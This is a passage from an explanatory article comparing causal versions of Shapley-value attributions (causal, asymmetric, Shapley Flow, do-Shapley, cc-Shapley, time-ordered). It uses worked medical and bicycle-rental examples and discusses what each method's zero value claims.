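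Heskes and colleagues tested the method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October but warm for December. The marginal values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature, while the asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season. The causal values gave credit to both temperature and season, and explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural and cite psychological theories of how people judge causes, but they didn't test the explanations on users.

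A causal Shapley value still attributes the model's output to its inputs. In the hospital where doctors mostly treated severe cases and severity wasn't an input to the model, treatment keeps its misleading value of +7.5. The do-operator changes which inputs the model receives, but it doesn't correct what the model learned from confounded data.

### Giving credit to links

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that these methods either ignore some effects or make causes share credit with their consequences. In their example, season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which wet the pavement, and a model predicts whether the pavement is slippery. The asymmetric version can give all the credit to the season, although turning off the sprinkler would also matter. The causal version credits both, but the season's share shrinks because the graph includes variables downstream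 of it.

Shapley Flow gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph rather than to its variables. All variables start at their values in a comparison case, and each arrow then passes on the new value of the variable at its start. When updates along a path change the model's output, every arrow on that path gets the change as credit. The method averages each arrow's credit over the orders in which a search can follow the paths from causes to output. For a variable in the middle of the graph, the total credit on incoming arrows equals the total on outgoing arrows.

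In the antibiotic example, the arrow from infection to prediction gets −10 and the arrow from antibiotic to prediction gets 0. The values on the arrows into infection must also sum to −10, split between the antibiotic and everything else that affects recovery. The split depends on whether the patient would have recovered without the drug, which can't be determined from the records. If the drug never prevents recovery, half of the treated patients who recovered would have done so anyway. With randomly chosen comparison patients, the arrow from antibiotic to infection gets −2.5 for such a patient but −8.75 for one who needed the drug. Besides the graph, this calculation requires equations for how each variable arises, including its random part.

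On linear models, Wang and colleagues found that Shapley Flow calculated both direct and indirect effects without error, while every other method they tested got at least one of the two wrong. They derived the correct effects from the same causal graph they gave Shapley Flow, so the result shows that the method computes the intended effects for a given graph but doesn't show that the graph is right.

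In their example from a health survey of 9,932 people, the choice of method determined whether age raised or lowered the predicted risk of death. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, age raised the risk by 0.10 in the marginal version and 0.16 in the asymmetric one, but lowered it by 0.26 in the conditional one. In the conditional version, learning the person's true age after their magnesium level lowered the prediction, because that level was typical of someone older than 40. Wang and colleagues describe their graph for these data as an oversimplification.

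### Explaining the real outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the model's output with the real outcome Y:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

Do-Shapley values are provably the only attributions that satisfy four causal axioms. One of these axioms requires a value of zero for any variable that doesn't affect the outcome in any context.

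In the antibiotic and vitamin examples, do-Shapley and causal Shapley values are the same because the model predicts correctly what would happen if someone cleared the infection. They differ in the hospital example, where severity is unrecorded. If the hospital treated everyone, the death rate would be 22.5% instead of 25.5%, so treatment has a do-Shapley value of −3 percentage points, while its causal Shapley value is +7.5 points.

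However, an analyst couldn't calculate the −3 from that hospital's data without knowing severity. A causal effect is identifiable if the graph and the observed data are enough to determine it, and do-Shapley values require this for every coalition. Jung and colleagues show that this requirement is met if no chain of hidden common causes connects a variable to one of its direct effects, which software can check quickly. Unrecorded severity violates this condition because it affects both treatment and death. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) simplifies the check by proving that if the effect of setting each variable alone is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any group of them.

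Do-Shapley values can still be hard to estimate when they are identifiable. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that the causal graph is known and that every combination of values has a positive probability. Long medical records will often violate the second assumption, since most combinations of diagnoses and drugs never occur.

Jung and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data with three causes and a known graph. Rankings from their most robust estimator had correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 with the true ranking, while rankings from conditional Shapley values had correlations of −0.74 to 0.52. This is good evidence of the difference between association and causation, but we can learn little from it about how the estimator performs when the graph is wrong.

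### Observing one variable and setting the rest

Do-Shapley values are of little use when a model predicts a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis. Changing a glucose reading or a breakfast doesn't give anyone diabetes, so both would get zero, although the reading is clearly informative. Martin and Haufe therefore observe the variable of interest and set only the others, which they call its context. Their cc-Shapley value ("cc" stands for causal context) averages these differences with the usual Shapley weights:

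$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_i,do(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_S)]$$

In the breakfast example, carbohydrate now gets 0 and glucose keeps its −0.06. These no longer add up to the whole change of −0.15, so the method does not satisfy completeness. The method treats a variable as observed when computing its own value, but as set when it is part of another variable's context, so there is no single value function to divide among the variables.

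The vitamin pill gets −2.5 despite having no effect. Patients who get the pill die less often because most of them have already recovered, and the method counts this association when it evaluates the pill alone.

| Method | Antibiotic and infection | Vitamin pill and infection | A variable gets zero if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, −10 | 0, −10 | the model ignores it |
| Conditional | −2.5, −7.5 | −2.5, −7.5 | learning it never changes the expected prediction |
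| Asymmetric, causes first | −5, −5 | 0, −10 | learning it changes nothing in any allowed order |
| Causal | −2.5, −7.5 | 0, −10 | setting it never changes the expected prediction |
| do-Shapley | −2.5, −7.5 | 0, −10 | setting it never changes the expected outcome |
| cc-Shapley | −2.5, −7.5 | −2.5, −10 | it is not a cause or effect of the outcome and shares no cause with it |

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how adding a second variable changed the apparent importance of the first. When the second variable was mostly a collider, observing it often changed the first variable's importance considerably, while setting it made almost no difference. An algorithm was able to infer the graphs from the data because the systems were linear and their noise had a suitable distribution.

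cc-Shapley values were also computed for measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were positive. This fits the theory, but agreement with the simple association is a weak test because that association may be confounded.

### What time order adds

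In a time series or a medical record, the dates supply some causal knowledge for free, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. If the players are time steps and must arrive in order, the asymmetric value of step t is

$$\phi_t=v(\{1,\dots,t\})-v(\{1,\dots,t-1\})$$

Adding steps only in time order takes n + 1 coalition scores instead of 2^n. Frye and colleagues applied this method to a recurrent network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. The time-ordered values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten. Networks trained on only the first t steps had accuracies close to the running total of the time-ordered values through step t, so the first 25 steps were nearly enough for the prediction.

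The readings that get the most credit were no more important to the seizure than the rest. Each recording is an arbitrary second from a seizure that usually lasts at least 30 seconds. If the recording had started 25 steps later, the credit would have gone to readings that now get almost none.

Time order doesn't rule out hidden common causes. Suppose an undiagnosed infection causes a fever on Monday and a high white blood cell count on Tuesday. Time-ordered values attribute whatever the two have in common to the fever, although it didn't raise the cell count. In the causal version, the analyst could put both in one group and declare a hidden common cause, but would lose the order between them.

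The dates in a record can also differ from the dates of the events. A doctor may note weight loss in spring and not diagnose the cancer that caused it until summer. Placing the weight loss first would then reverse cause and effect.

### Causal graphs for text

It is less clear what a causal graph over words would represent. Word order doesn't always match the order of events, since "The bridge closed because of the flood" mentions the effect first. Martin and Haufe point out that a causal graph needs variables that keep the same meaning throughout the data, which they say images don't have. Word positions don't keep the same meaning either, because the fifth word of one review has no particular relation to the fifth word of another.

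One possible graph would describe how the text came to be written. The writer's opinion and intentions would be hidden common causes of nearly every word. To work out the effect of changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, we would need to know what the writer would have written next, and we can't infer that from the rest of the review. Another graph could describe the events in the text, with variables such as "flood" and "closure". It might be useful for a collection of accident reports, but someone would have to extract the events first, and the players would be events instead of words.

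Text from a language model is an exception, because every token can affect all later ones and, for a fixed prompt, there are no hidden common causes. An analyst could compute causal Shapley values by overwriting tokens and letting the model continue, but would have to generate many new continuations. The resulting values would describe how the model writes, not the events it writes about.

### Different claims of irrelevance

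*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) starts from the opposite question of what it means for a variable not to matter. It calls each precise answer a null importance, by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics. The antibiotic and the vitamin pill show how the answers differ.

| Claim | Antibiotic | Vitamin pill |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: the model's output doesn't depend on it | True | True |
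| Conditional: it says nothing about death once the infection result is known | True | True |
| Risk-based: the best predictions are as good without it | True | True |
| Marginal: it has no association with death | False | False |
| Causal: giving it would not change the risk of death | False | True |

The two differ only in the causal claim. The coin toss makes it possible to test that claim in the trial because, as Raskutti and colleagues show, the marginal and causal claims are equivalent under randomization. The vitamin pill was not assigned at random, so its association with survival is misleading.

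Two kinds of Shapley value can differ for the same variable without either being wrong, because their value functions concern different claims. The same applies to definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected trait such as race, while counterfactual fairness requires that changing the trait would not change the predictions.

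A variable's causal Shapley value is zero if setting the variable doesn't change the expected prediction in any coalition. The value can also be zero when setting the variable changes the expected prediction in some coalitions, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they did for the first input in the earlier two-input model. Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that such cancellation is common.

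### Why not estimate the effect directly?

Someone who knows the graph well enough to compute these values could often estimate the causal effect instead. For the antibiotic, that effect is a ten-point reduction in the risk of death, and none of the attributions in the comparison gives it. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) takes this approach to a model's output, treating each input in turn as a treatment and estimating its average effect on the output, without dividing a total among the inputs.

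Wang and colleagues reply that a causal graph can answer one what-if question, but summarizing many such answers is a separate problem. Jung and colleagues likewise distinguish measuring each cause's contribution from estimating its effect. The antibiotic example supports them, because the separate effects don't add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. Setting the antibiotic lowers the expected prediction by 5 points from the average and clearing the infection lowers it by 10, but the patient's prediction is only 10 points below average. Adding the two effects would count the antibiotic's benefit twice, since it works by clearing the infection. Dividing the 10 points requires a rule, and the Shapley value is a reasonable one.

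The reply justifies these values as explanations of one prediction, but not as a guide to treatment. The division of credit also depends on which variables the analyst lists. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) shows this with a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking. Adding the parents' genes to the graph changes the shares credited to the patient's own genes and to smoking, although the model and the patient are the same. In the antibiotic trial, listing the coin toss as another player would change the antibiotic's causal Shapley value from −2.5 to about −1.7, although the drug's effect on the risk of death would still be ten points.
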